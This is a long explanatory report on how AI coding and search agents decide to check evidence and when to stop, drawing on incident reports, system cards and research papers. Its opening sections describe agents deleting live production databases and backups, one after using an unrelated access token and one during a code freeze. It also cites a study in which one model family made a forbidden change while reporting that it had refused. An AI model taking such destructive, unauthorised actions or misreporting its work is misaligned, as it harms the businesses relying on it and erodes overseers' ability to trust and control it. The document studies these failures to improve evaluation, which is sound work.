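PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database, which its customers depended on. Most of the public details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day as lifeof_jer.

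According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a practice copy of the system, when a credential didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted a storage volume with one request to the cloud provider, Railway. The volume held the production data and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

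Neither the failed credential nor the token showed that the volume belonged only to staging. The agent could have looked up which environments used the volume and what deletion does to backups, probably in a minute or so. Suppose fixing the credential was worth ten minutes of a developer's time. The outage lasted 1,800 minutes, so even ignoring the lost data, the agent needed to be at least 99.4% sure before it deleted anything. To justify skipping a one-minute check, it needed to be more than 99.94% sure.

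Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* reports that when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. This fits the sequence of events, but a language model can write a plausible explanation for a mistake whatever caused it, so a log of what the agent opened is better evidence. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane put more of the blame on the surrounding systems. The token had broad permissions, and Railway's interface required no confirmation.

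In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the lost data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), from the security company Secure.com, appears to cover the same incident. The developer had given the agent broad access to the live database and told it to run whatever commands it needed. Listing the tables might not have prevented the mistake, because a test copy usually has the same ones. Comparing the database's address with the project's production settings would have taken seconds and could have shown that the database was live.

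More evidence wouldn't prevent every accident like this. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. If the agent had been told about the freeze, it already had all the evidence it needed.

### What developers measure before release

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test in which evaluators plant a user's changes where the agent is likely to overwrite them. GPT-5.6 Sol left the changes intact 83% of the time, but it both left them intact and completed the task correctly only 44% of the time. Reporting both figures is sensible because an agent that never edits anything would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

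OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses simulated workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, so the agent has to work out which one the user means. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a policy that told the agent when to get the user's approval.

| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
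|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Any of the outcomes tracked | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy made a large difference to Sol, so a rate like 38% reflects both the model and its instructions. OpenAI doesn't report how many of these tasks the agents finished, or how often they asked for approval they didn't need. Those figures matter because an agent that gave up at the first doubt would have a perfect record. The card also omits the number of runs behind each rate. This matters for the rates of 0%, because even 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

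These rates include harm that wasn't caused by a missing check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the underlying model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that it represents such actions as transgressive while taking them, a problem that looking up another fact wouldn't correct.

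### Building the test

A test of whether an agent checks before acting needs a decisive fact that the agent can find but doesn't see at the start. Suppose the task is to delete a folder of old exports, and a settings file elsewhere in the project shows whether a nightly job still uses the folder. The evaluator makes two versions of the task that differ only in that file. The folder is safe to delete in only one of them, so an agent that always deletes or always refuses will fail one version.

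Each version should also have a reversible form, where deleted files go to a recycle bin, and a permanent form, where they can't be recovered. The instructions specify which form applies and give the share of such folders still in use, about one in ten. Suppose a correct deletion adds 1 point, finding and reading the settings subtracts 0.2, and a wrong deletion subtracts 1 if reversible and 99 if permanent.

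| Behaviour | Reversible | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.80 | −9.00 |
| Check, then delete if safe | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Never delete | 0 | 0 |

The best agent checks before deleting only when it can't undo the deletion. An agent that checks every time loses 0.10 per reversible task by over-searching, which a test with only permanent deletions would not show.

Whether an action is reversible depends on more than the tool. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) includes a task in which an agent must not make a change until an advisory board has approved it. If the agent makes the change too early, someone can reset the database field, but that doesn't undo the breach of authority.

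A version with the decisive fact in the prompt is also worth running. If the agent still deletes the folder, something other than a lack of evidence is causing the error.

The harness should log every file or state the agent inspects, with the time and version, and mark which tools only read and which change something. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) sorted tools this way using their documentation and observed effects. Its system holds back any state-changing action until a stronger model has reviewed it. An evaluator can hold back an attempted deletion in the same way and record it without letting it run.

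If the actions do run, the evaluator should compare the system's state before and after the run. Khurdi did this across 2,128 runs of nine models and found one model family that made the forbidden change while reporting that it had refused. A judge reading only the transcript would have marked those runs as safe.

This test also needs repeated runs. Claude Opus 4.6 made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and it would take 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

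A gate that screens commands can't replace this test. The gate in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) blocks commands that are invalid in the environment, such as those that use an option the installed tool lacks, but it would let through a valid command aimed at the wrong folder.

### Why counting reads isn't enough

A simpler measure is the number of files an agent reads per edit. The website vibecodehq reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse 6,852 session logs from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. *AMD Director Documents Claude Code's Decline* reports that the agent now read about a third as much code before editing as it once had, and rewrote whole files twice as often.

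A drop that large is a reasonable cause for concern when the same team is doing similar work. Anthropic had in fact lowered the product's default reasoning effort that spring and made a caching change that dropped earlier reasoning from the conversation. But the ratio doesn't show whether any particular edit lacked evidence.

As with searches, an agent can make many reads and still not open the file that matters, such as the settings file in the exports task. The ratio also depends on the work, since renaming a function may take one search and forty edits. Reads may not be counted if the agent prints files with a general shell command. If the harness requires a read before every edit, the count partly reflects that requirement rather than the agent's decision to check.

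A read can also be out of date, because the user or another agent may have changed the file since. finisky's *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* explains that the tool checks for this by comparing when the file last changed with when the agent last read it.

Longer runs weren't a sign of better investigation in DoGBench either. Liu, Silva and colleagues found no clear relationship between the causes of failure and the length of the trace, and a correlation of only 0.03 between an item's difficulty and the number of tool actions. An agent can stop investigating early and then spend many steps polishing the result.

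A better measure is the share of runs in which the agent saw the current version of the decisive fact before taking any action that depended on it. In the exports task, that means opening the settings file before trying to delete the folder. Runs in which the agent neither opened the file nor tried to delete anything need a separate count, because the agent may have been cautious or just run out of steps.

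## Finding out what makes an agent stop

An agent can take about the right number of steps without responding to its evidence. This weakness may not show until a tool breaks, the step limit changes or the evidence arrives later than usual.

### Stopping rules that look alike

Suppose three agents use the same search tool, which sometimes fails and returns irrelevant text. The clock agent answers at its sixth action. The deadline agent answers at its last allowed action. The evidence agent answers after five useless results in a row. The table shows the action at which each agent answers.

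| Agent | Tool fails from the start, 8 actions allowed | Tool fails from the third result on, 8 allowed | Tool fails from the start, 16 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Deadline | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Evidence | 6 | 8 | 6 |

An evaluator who ran only the first test couldn't tell the clock agent from the evidence agent, because both take the same number of steps and, if they know the same amount, get the same score. In the second test, the evidence agent looks like the deadline agent. The evaluator needs several conditions to tell all three apart.

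### A search tool that fails on purpose

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, built such a test to study over-searching, the reverse of jumping to conclusions. The questions come from HotpotQA, and each has its own ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. The agent can take up to eight actions, each of which is to search, look up a keyword or finish. When the tool fails, it returns a paragraph that belongs to another question and is almost always useless.

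The tool follows one of six failure patterns: it works throughout, fails throughout, recovers after one, two or three failed results, or works for two results and then fails for good. An agent that gives up at the first useless result loses whenever the tool would have recovered, and one that never gives up wastes its whole budget when the tool fails throughout. A sensible agent becomes more likely to stop with each useless result in a row, and restarts the count after a useful one.

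Zhang and colleagues recorded three things after each result:

- For the agent's judgment, they made a copy of the conversation and asked whether the last result was useful or useless.
- For its beliefs, they used another copy to ask how likely it was to succeed if it continued and if it answered now.
- For its action, they recorded what it did next in the original conversation.

The researchers discarded the copies, so these questions couldn't influence the run. An agent that searches too long might be misjudging the results, overestimating the value of continuing, or failing to act on what it has concluded. The three records help distinguish between these explanations.

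### The time-matched contrast

If a tool fails from the start, an agent may answer more often after four or five failed results than after one or two just because it has taken more actions. A check that compares these two rates would therefore also pass a clock agent. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action scored +0.50 on this check.

The time-matched contrast compares decisions made at the same step after two kinds of history. In an unbroken history, the agent has judged every result so far useless. In a broken history, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The contrast, Δ, is the probability of answering after an unbroken history minus the probability after a broken one. These are invented rates for two agents.

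| Results so far | Clock agent: unbroken | Clock agent: broken | Evidence agent: unbroken | Evidence agent: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% | 75% | 20% |

The clock agent's differences are all zero, so its Δ is 0. The evidence agent's differences are 0, 15, 50 and 55 points. If every cell holds the same number of decisions, its Δ is their average, +0.30. The simpler check would give a misleading result for the clock agent. The agent answers 25% of the time on average after four or five results, so if it never answers after one or two, it scores +0.25 on that check.

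Real data have uneven numbers of decisions, so each step gets a weight of *ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of unbroken and broken histories at that step. A step with 50 of each has a weight of 25, and a step with 90 and 10 has a weight of 9. Zhang and colleagues use decisions after three to six results and leave out the final action because any agent has a reason to answer then. They also require the run of useless results in a broken history to be at least two shorter than the total number of results.

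A negative Δ isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent that found something useful earlier may have good reason to answer, and that lowers Δ. Zhang and colleagues therefore also fitted a model that estimates the effect of one more useless result separately from the effect of already having a useful one.

The contrast also can't detect a very patient agent. A simulated agent that stopped after seven useless results scored zero, because a limit of eight actions gave it no chance to stop early. The runs with 16 actions left more room to stop, but without any added instructions, Llama-3.1-8B still answered only 16 of 300 questions when the tool was dead, and Qwen3-8B answered 13. A slightly higher threshold therefore doesn't explain why they kept going.

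### Agents recognised the failure and kept searching

Zhang and colleagues tested seven agents. Every agent whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Apart from Qwen2.5-7B and Search-R1, the agents also called a paragraph with the necessary facts useful 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it, so they weren't simply calling everything useless.

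Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models answered on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. The unaided open models all had a negative Δ, between −0.11 and −0.02. In the separate statistical model, each further useless result lowered the three smallest models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points.

Answering at that point would usually have raised the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 such questions on its own, but when the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right. For the three smallest models, a forced answer was right 15–17% of the time, while continuing led to a right answer at most 7% of the time and took about 2.5 more calls.

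It is less clear whether these agents *should* have answered. The test scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, so guessing can't lower the score. Haiku's 114 right answers came with 170 wrong ones. If a wrong answer lost more than 0.67 points for each point a right answer gained, forcing Haiku to answer would lower its score. For the smallest models, that threshold is about 0.2. The test also gives no credit for telling the user that the search tool is broken, though that might be the best response in ordinary use.

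The agents' beliefs didn't explain their behaviour either. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, which could account for some of its searching, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them. These estimates are only self-reports, and the question used to get them didn't specify how many actions remained.

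### What happened when the prompt said more

The agents' basic instructions left out the step limit and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing might have seemed reasonable. Zhang and colleagues tried several additions to these instructions. The step-limit and stated-rule prompts also allowed agents to answer from memory, and the price prompt included the step limit. The table gives Δ for the four open models.

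| Addition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Step limit, with a countdown | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Stopping rule in words | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Price of 0.05 per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not run |
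| Harness forces an answer | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Permission hardly changed Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. It made Qwen3-8B answer sooner, but when the tool recovered after three failures, the model answered too soon on 55% of questions, before seeing any real result. Its success in that condition fell from 50.0% to 36.7%. Its success rose from 0.7% to 20.0% when the tool was dead, but fell slightly overall.

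The stopping rule told agents to answer after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it even partly. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 56.5% of questions when the tool wasn't working.

The running count went further than the stated rule by putting each judgment and the current total into the conversation and asking the agent to weigh continuing against answering. The agent still didn't base its decision to stop on the total. Qwen2.5-7B's success rose from 19.2% to 36.0%, but it achieved this by answering early, regardless of what it had found.

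Telling the models their action limit improved their scores, and for some models it matched or beat the harness rule. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 32.8% of questions with the limit stated and 23.7% with the harness rule. But on questions where the tool never worked, the three smallest models gave 51–79% of their answers at the last possible action. Doubling the limit confirmed that they were delaying their answers until the limit. The table covers these questions, with the result for the 8-action limit first and the 16-action limit second.

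| Agent | Limit stated: median answering action | Limit stated: calls | Harness rule: median answering action | Harness rule: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8, 16 | 6.8, 13.4 | 2, 2 | 2.8, 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8, 16 | 7.0, 14.4 | 6, 6 | 5.1, 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8, 16 | 5.8, 12.0 | 6, 6 | 5.1, 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6, 7 | 4.6, 6.7 | 6, 6 | 5.0, 5.0 |

After five useless results, an agent has the same evidence whether it has three actions left or eleven. The smallest models roughly doubled their calls without any gain in success. (Qwen2.5-7B answers at its second action under the harness rule because it often answers after one result on its own.)

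The price condition is a better test, because waiting for the deadline isn't a mistake when calls carry no penalty, just as drawing every bead isn't when draws carry none. When each call took 0.05 of a right answer off the score, the smallest models still gave 53–86% of their answers at the last action if the tool was dead, and their success after penalties barely changed.

The price worked much better on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model answered almost every question and reached 66.3% success, compared with 61.1% under the harness rule on the same 200 questions. Part of that lead came from fixes to how the program read Haiku's output, which the earlier runs lacked. Haiku's stopping still didn't follow the evidence. The contrast, which here compares a tool that failed from the start with one that failed from the third result, was only +0.01. Even so, a developer who wants good answers at a known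 price may do well with an agent that stops at about the same point whatever the evidence, as long as the tasks stay similar.

### Forcing the answer

Under the harness rule, an agent that has judged five results in a row useless can only answer. The rule itself makes stopping depend on the evidence, so the positive Δ is expected. The useful result is that success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

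Some of this gain came from forcing the models to answer, regardless of timing. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each model's judgments with random ones that were "useless" equally often, the rule still produced about three-quarters of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B, about half for Llama-3.1-8B and a fifth for Qwen3-8B. A simple program that labeled a result useless if it shared few words with the question did about as well as the models' own judgments, although unrelated paragraphs are unusually easy to detect by word overlap.

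The rule requires three to five extra judgments per question. A keyword program that reads the agent's reasoning can replace them, and for three of the four open models, success stayed within one point of what the original rule achieved. The program doesn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely writes down an assessment of a result.

A threshold of five also works well only for these failure patterns. When Zhang and colleagues made the tool recover after five failures, the rule forced an answer just before the evidence would have arrived. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0% to 19.7%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 42.7% to 29.0%. A rule that prevents over-searching can make an agent stop too early if tools recover later than the rule's designer expected.

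Zhang and colleagues defined the contrast after seeing earlier results, so they repeated the main tests on 300 new questions, and every test passed. However, the results come mostly from small models on eight-action tasks with artificial failures. When the failed results were on-topic paragraphs, fewer were correctly judged useless (84–97%), and agents answered after five useless results on 2–23% of questions. Claude Sonnet 5, tested on only 100 questions, was the only unaided model whose stopping depended partly on the evidence, but it ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the harness rule would have made it answer. Zhang and colleagues tested none of the strongest models of late 2026.

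### How one fault can cause both errors

If an agent ignores its evidence, something else determines when it stops. An agent that always answers at its sixth action searches too long when two results settle the question and stops too early when the decisive page would have been the ninth result. Moving its stopping point earlier or later reduces one error but increases the other. Liu, Silva and colleagues mention, in discussing their documentation agents, that models may stop according to the number of turns instead of checking for a decisive fact.

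When Zhang and colleagues turned on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, the model went from stopping too late to stopping too early. With a dead tool, it answered 97% of questions, up from 11%. When the tool recovered after two failures, it answered before getting any real result on 47% of questions, up from 2%, and its Δ was about zero. Average success over four failure patterns still rose from 46.4% to 54.0%. When the model was also told the step limit, reasoning made it answer before getting any real result on 77% of questions where the tool recovered, and lowered average success from 57.6% to 52.5%.

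Search-R1 made both errors in the same test. When the search tool didn't work, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and kept searching until it ran out of actions on 45%.

Roh and Han (2026) found in *HALT*, using two versions of a search agent, that a signal based on the evidence can correct both errors. They started with a list of the facts each question requires. A small trained model checked the retrieved sentences against the list, and the harness stopped the agent once every fact had support.

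The agent built on a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) used all eight of its allowed searches on 78–88% of questions. On HotpotQA, stopping it when the list was complete cut its average from 5.7 searches to 3.2, while accuracy went from 30.6% to 29.7%. The agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model almost always stopped by itself, but on 51% of HotpotQA questions it did so before the list was complete. When Roh and Han made it continue on those questions, its accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Lowering the search limit for both agents would have helped the smaller one but harmed the larger one.

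These results use lists taken from HotpotQA's own annotations, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. When a model wrote the lists from the question alone, the check still saved searches without much loss of accuracy, but it saved fewer.

### Over-searching on other tasks

Useless results can prompt agents to search more. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisier collection of web pages, the cost per correct response rose 3.6-fold, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%.

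The trade-off that o4-mini showed when its search limit rose also appears across nine models. Adding search raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%. Few web pages say that nobody knows the answer to a question. When all the relevant evidence indicated that a question was unanswerable, models declined at least 89% of the time, but only 13–22% of the documents they retrieved for unanswerable questions contained such evidence. Without it, an agent may treat an unanswerable question as one that needs more searching.

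Prompts helped here too, but only partly. Correct refusals rose from 50.2% to between 60.2% and 63.4% when models were told they could decline, were shown examples, or had to assess the question first. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 1.5 points.

Larger models on longer tasks also keep searching after they stop finding useful evidence. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had marked the relevant documents for each of its 830 questions.

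| Agent | Accuracy | Median searches | Runs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 1.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 12.8% |

The relevant documents that a run found usually turned up early. Successful runs stopped soon afterwards, while unsuccessful ones continued for much longer without finding the rest. Liu and Zhu call these later searches a wasted tail, although the agents couldn't have known at the time that the searches would be wasted. A good searcher also needs fewer searches because its queries work. Liu and Zhu estimate that a cap of 20 searches would keep at most 86–92% of each agent's correct answers. GLM 5.1's accuracy would fall by at least 6 to 10 percentage points, so the cap is worthwhile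 only if searches are fairly expensive.

*From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) instead attributes agents' persistence to "inertia bias", in which a model loses objectivity about its own past actions. Its proposed agent keeps parts of the work in separate contexts and performed better than the baseline agent, with 33% lower token costs. Zhang and colleagues' agents judged irrelevant results correctly, so distorted judgment can't explain their persistence in those cases. It may contribute when results look relevant, since the agents' judgments were less accurate there.

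### Making the agent commit late in the run

Other changes to the harness also work without retraining the model. In *Track, Rank, Crack*, Ning Liu (2026) prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to update a set of notes on every turn. The notes listed confirmed facts with their sources, possible answers ranked by support, and open questions. Keeping these notes improved the model's reasoning, but on 24.7% of four-step questions it used up all 20 turns without answering.

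The remedy was a commitment trigger. If the agent has used 70% of its turns (14 of 20) and has at least two confirmed facts, it receives a message to answer from its notes without searching further.

| Setup (405 four-step questions) | Correct | Ran out of turns | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, no trigger | 49.1% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Notes, trigger at turn 6 | 48.1% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
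| Notes, trigger at turn 10 | 52.8% | 4.2% | 55.2% |
| Notes, trigger at turn 14 | 53.1% | 11.1% | 58.9% |
| Notes, trigger at turn 16 | 51.4% | 14.8% | 59.7% |
| Plain *ReAct*, no trigger | 42.0% | 17.8% | 51.1% |

The trigger at turn 14 raised accuracy by four points, or about 16 questions. The trigger at turn 6 lowered overall accuracy because it forced answers too soon. The differences between turns 10 and 16 are too small to identify a best time, especially since Ning Liu chose the time using the same questions.

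The same message at turn 14 raised plain *ReAct*'s score by only 0.2 points, about one question. Ning Liu concludes that an agent needs organised notes before it can benefit from being told to commit. Liu also reports that 92% of the runs that ran out of turns had the right answer in their history, and infers that these agents had found it but failed to commit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each question has only 20 paragraphs and each search returns three. An agent that keeps searching for 20 turns has probably seen most of them, including the one with the answer.

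Apart from the two-fact minimum, the trigger depends only on the turn limit. With limits of 10, 15 and 20 turns, the best trigger times were turns 6, 10 and 14. With a limit of 40, the 70% rule would let the agent search until turn 28, whatever it had found. A version that made the agent commit once it had resolved every sub-question did worse, at 47.2%, partly because agents listed the wrong sub-questions or marked them resolved on weak evidence.

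### Keeping the search state outside the model

Kausik and colleagues' Context Gathering Decision Process treats search as a trade-off between success and tool calls. After every step, a separate model call, rather than the agent itself, updates a list of at most six established facts and open questions. The agent sees this list instead of its full history. All their experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

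The list helped most on multi-step questions. The score rose from 14.4% to 25.9% with IRCoT, a harness that alternates reasoning and retrieval. With *ReAct*, it rose from 29.6% to 36.8%. Gains on questions about long conversations and code were mostly smaller, and a few scores fell slightly. Plain paragraphs usually worked better than a fixed data format, which tended to fill with "no evidence" entries.

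Their second change, the exhaustion gate, determines when the agent stops searching. A program checks whether the agent's queries have become similar and whether its searches have stopped returning new passages. If both remain true for several rounds, the harness forces the agent to answer. The gate raised scores by 1.1 to 6.9 points, averaged over three harnesses. It also cut token use by up to 39%.

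Asking a model to judge whether the search had stalled was much less reliable. The table gives the results for IRCoT on questions about code.

| What decides that the search has stalled | Change in score (points) | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Program | +16.2 | −39% |
| Model, told to be cautious about stopping | −3.3 | +159% |
| Model, neutral prompt | −5.0 | −56% |

The cautious prompt led to over-searching and the neutral one to stopping too early, so neither wording solved the problem.

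Unlike a timer, the gate responds to what the searches return, but it measures whether results are new rather than whether they are useful. Zhang and colleagues' broken tool could return a different irrelevant paragraph every time. If the agent kept rewording its queries, the gate might never act, even though the agent judged every result useless. A harness could check for both repetition and irrelevance.

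A harness can instead block agents that try to stop too early. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Jason Liu (2026) lets an agent finish only if every claim in its answer points to evidence in the trace and a program can rebuild the claimed value from that evidence. On synthetic tasks with injected faults, this check let through none of 288 unsafe completions, while a comparison critic let through 252. But in a second study, agents recovered in only 18 of 66 runs, so blocking an agent from finishing doesn't ensure that it finds what is missing. The check also doesn't detect misleading evidence, so it would have let the library agent finish after one search.

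## Using confidence and internal signals to detect early commitment

Forcing an agent to answer at every step, and then making it continue, takes many extra runs per question. An evaluator could avoid most of these runs if an ordinary run contained a warning sign of early commitment. Two possible signs are the confidence an agent states and the numbers a model computes internally. Both are somewhat informative, but they mostly indicate whether the agent will succeed or whether it has settled on an answer, and an agent can fail or settle without having stopped too early.

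### Coding agents' estimates of their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult software tasks and asked a separate copy of the same model how likely the work was to succeed. In the first version, the copy gave its estimate before the work began, after seeing the task and the existing code. In the second, it gave its estimate afterwards and also saw the finished patch. In the third, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate. The copy could read files but not run anything.

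| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average is far too high. This matters for stopping because a confident agent expects little gain from another check. Suppose one more round of testing would repair half of all faulty patches, and is worth running only if it raises the chance of a correct patch by more than 20 percentage points. At 77% confidence, the agent would expect a gain of only 11.5 points, so it would submit. At the true success rate of 22%, the gain would be 39 points, nearly twice the threshold. The experiment doesn't show that agents stopped for this reason, though, because the estimates didn't come from the copy of the agent that decided to submit.

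Overestimation would be easy to correct if the estimates still ranked successes above failures. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Estimates made after the work scored between 0.51 and 0.58, and those made before it scored between 0.53 and 0.64. The earlier estimates scored slightly higher for every model, although the differences could be due to chance. Seeing a plausible patch may raise a model's confidence even when the patch is wrong. On a task about a browser's dark mode, the estimate rose from 45% to 82% after the model saw the patch, which failed.

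Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so subtracting a fixed amount would have worked as well. The other two models' estimates fell further on failures than on successes, but neither difference was statistically significant. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer read further, found code that would drop the new field from the output, and gave the fix a 25% chance. Bug-hunting reviews averaged 23.4 steps and ordinary ones 12.7, so some of the benefit may come from reading more evidence rather than from the critical wording.

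Estimates made during the work were no better as a warning. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% when three-quarters was done. The drop was slightly larger on tasks the agent later solved.

### Confidence at the last step

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five open models state their confidence with every tool call on long research tasks. At the last step, confidence predicted whether a run would succeed with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60, and combining confidence with other signals didn't help. The agents were also overconfident, averaging 77% confidence halfway through, while only 31% of the runs succeeded.

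Li and colleagues suggest that early confidence is a poor guide because agents change approach. In 87% of BrowseComp runs, the agent explicitly changed approach at least once, and its confidence in a lead it later drops has little bearing on its final answer. Agents changed approach less on command-line tasks, where actions alter files, and AUROC halfway through the run was 0.66 to 0.78 on those tasks.

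The ranking score at the end of the command-line tasks was 0.79 to 0.87, so the poor ranking that Kaddour and colleagues found doesn't hold for all coding work. These agents may have done better because they were rating their own runs and had seen what their commands did. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that confidence scores could rank runs but needed recalibration before they could be treated as probabilities.

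Low final confidence is a fairly reliable sign of failure. On average, 95% of the runs that ended below 80% confidence were wrong, but these made up only 46% of all wrong runs. In the rest, the agent finished wrong but at least 80% confident, as the library agent might have done after reading one convincing page about Edwin Marsh.

More work after low-confidence finishes also improved accuracy. Li and colleagues restarted runs that ended below 90% confidence and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, this raised accuracy more than interrupting runs whenever confidence dipped. The result suggests that some of those runs had stopped too early, although restarting a run differs from continuing it.

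A confidence score can look informative only because it tracks the length of the run. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its chance of success at each step in three simulated environments. Its stated confidence reached AUROCs of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85, while a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Further tests on the live agent showed that it had mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is closer to what an evaluator needs to spot an early stop.

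### Comparing hidden states across runs

At each layer, a language model represents the text it has processed as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta tested whether hidden states can be used to tell that an agent has settled on a course. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions, with enough randomness for the runs to differ. At step 4 of each run, they took a hidden state from the model's middle layer. They then calculated the average similarity between pairs of runs and compared it with how much the runs varied in length. For example, two runs of 12 and 13 steps count as stable, while two runs of 5 and 25 steps count as variable.

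Questions with more similar hidden states had more stable runs (r = −0.35), so similarity accounts for about 12% of the differences in stability. Mehta and Datta found this correlation by searching 55 combinations of step and layer, which makes a chance result more likely. However, the correlation remained significant after they corrected for this, and the pattern also appeared in two other models.

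In further tests, Mehta and Datta found limits to what the measure can show. Runs that retrieve the same pages have similar hidden states whatever the agent has decided, because the agent is reading the same text. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted stability better than hidden states did (r = −0.63), and after controlling for that overlap, they found no significant link between hidden states and stability. The link also appeared only on easy questions, with a correlation of −0.57, compared with −0.02 on hard ones.

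The similarity of hidden states across runs also doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.90 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer. If ten runs of the library agent all opened the page about Marsh, their hidden states would probably be very similar, and all ten answers would be wrong. The measure detects when the agent has settled on an answer, but settling by step 4 is a fault only if later evidence would have changed that answer.

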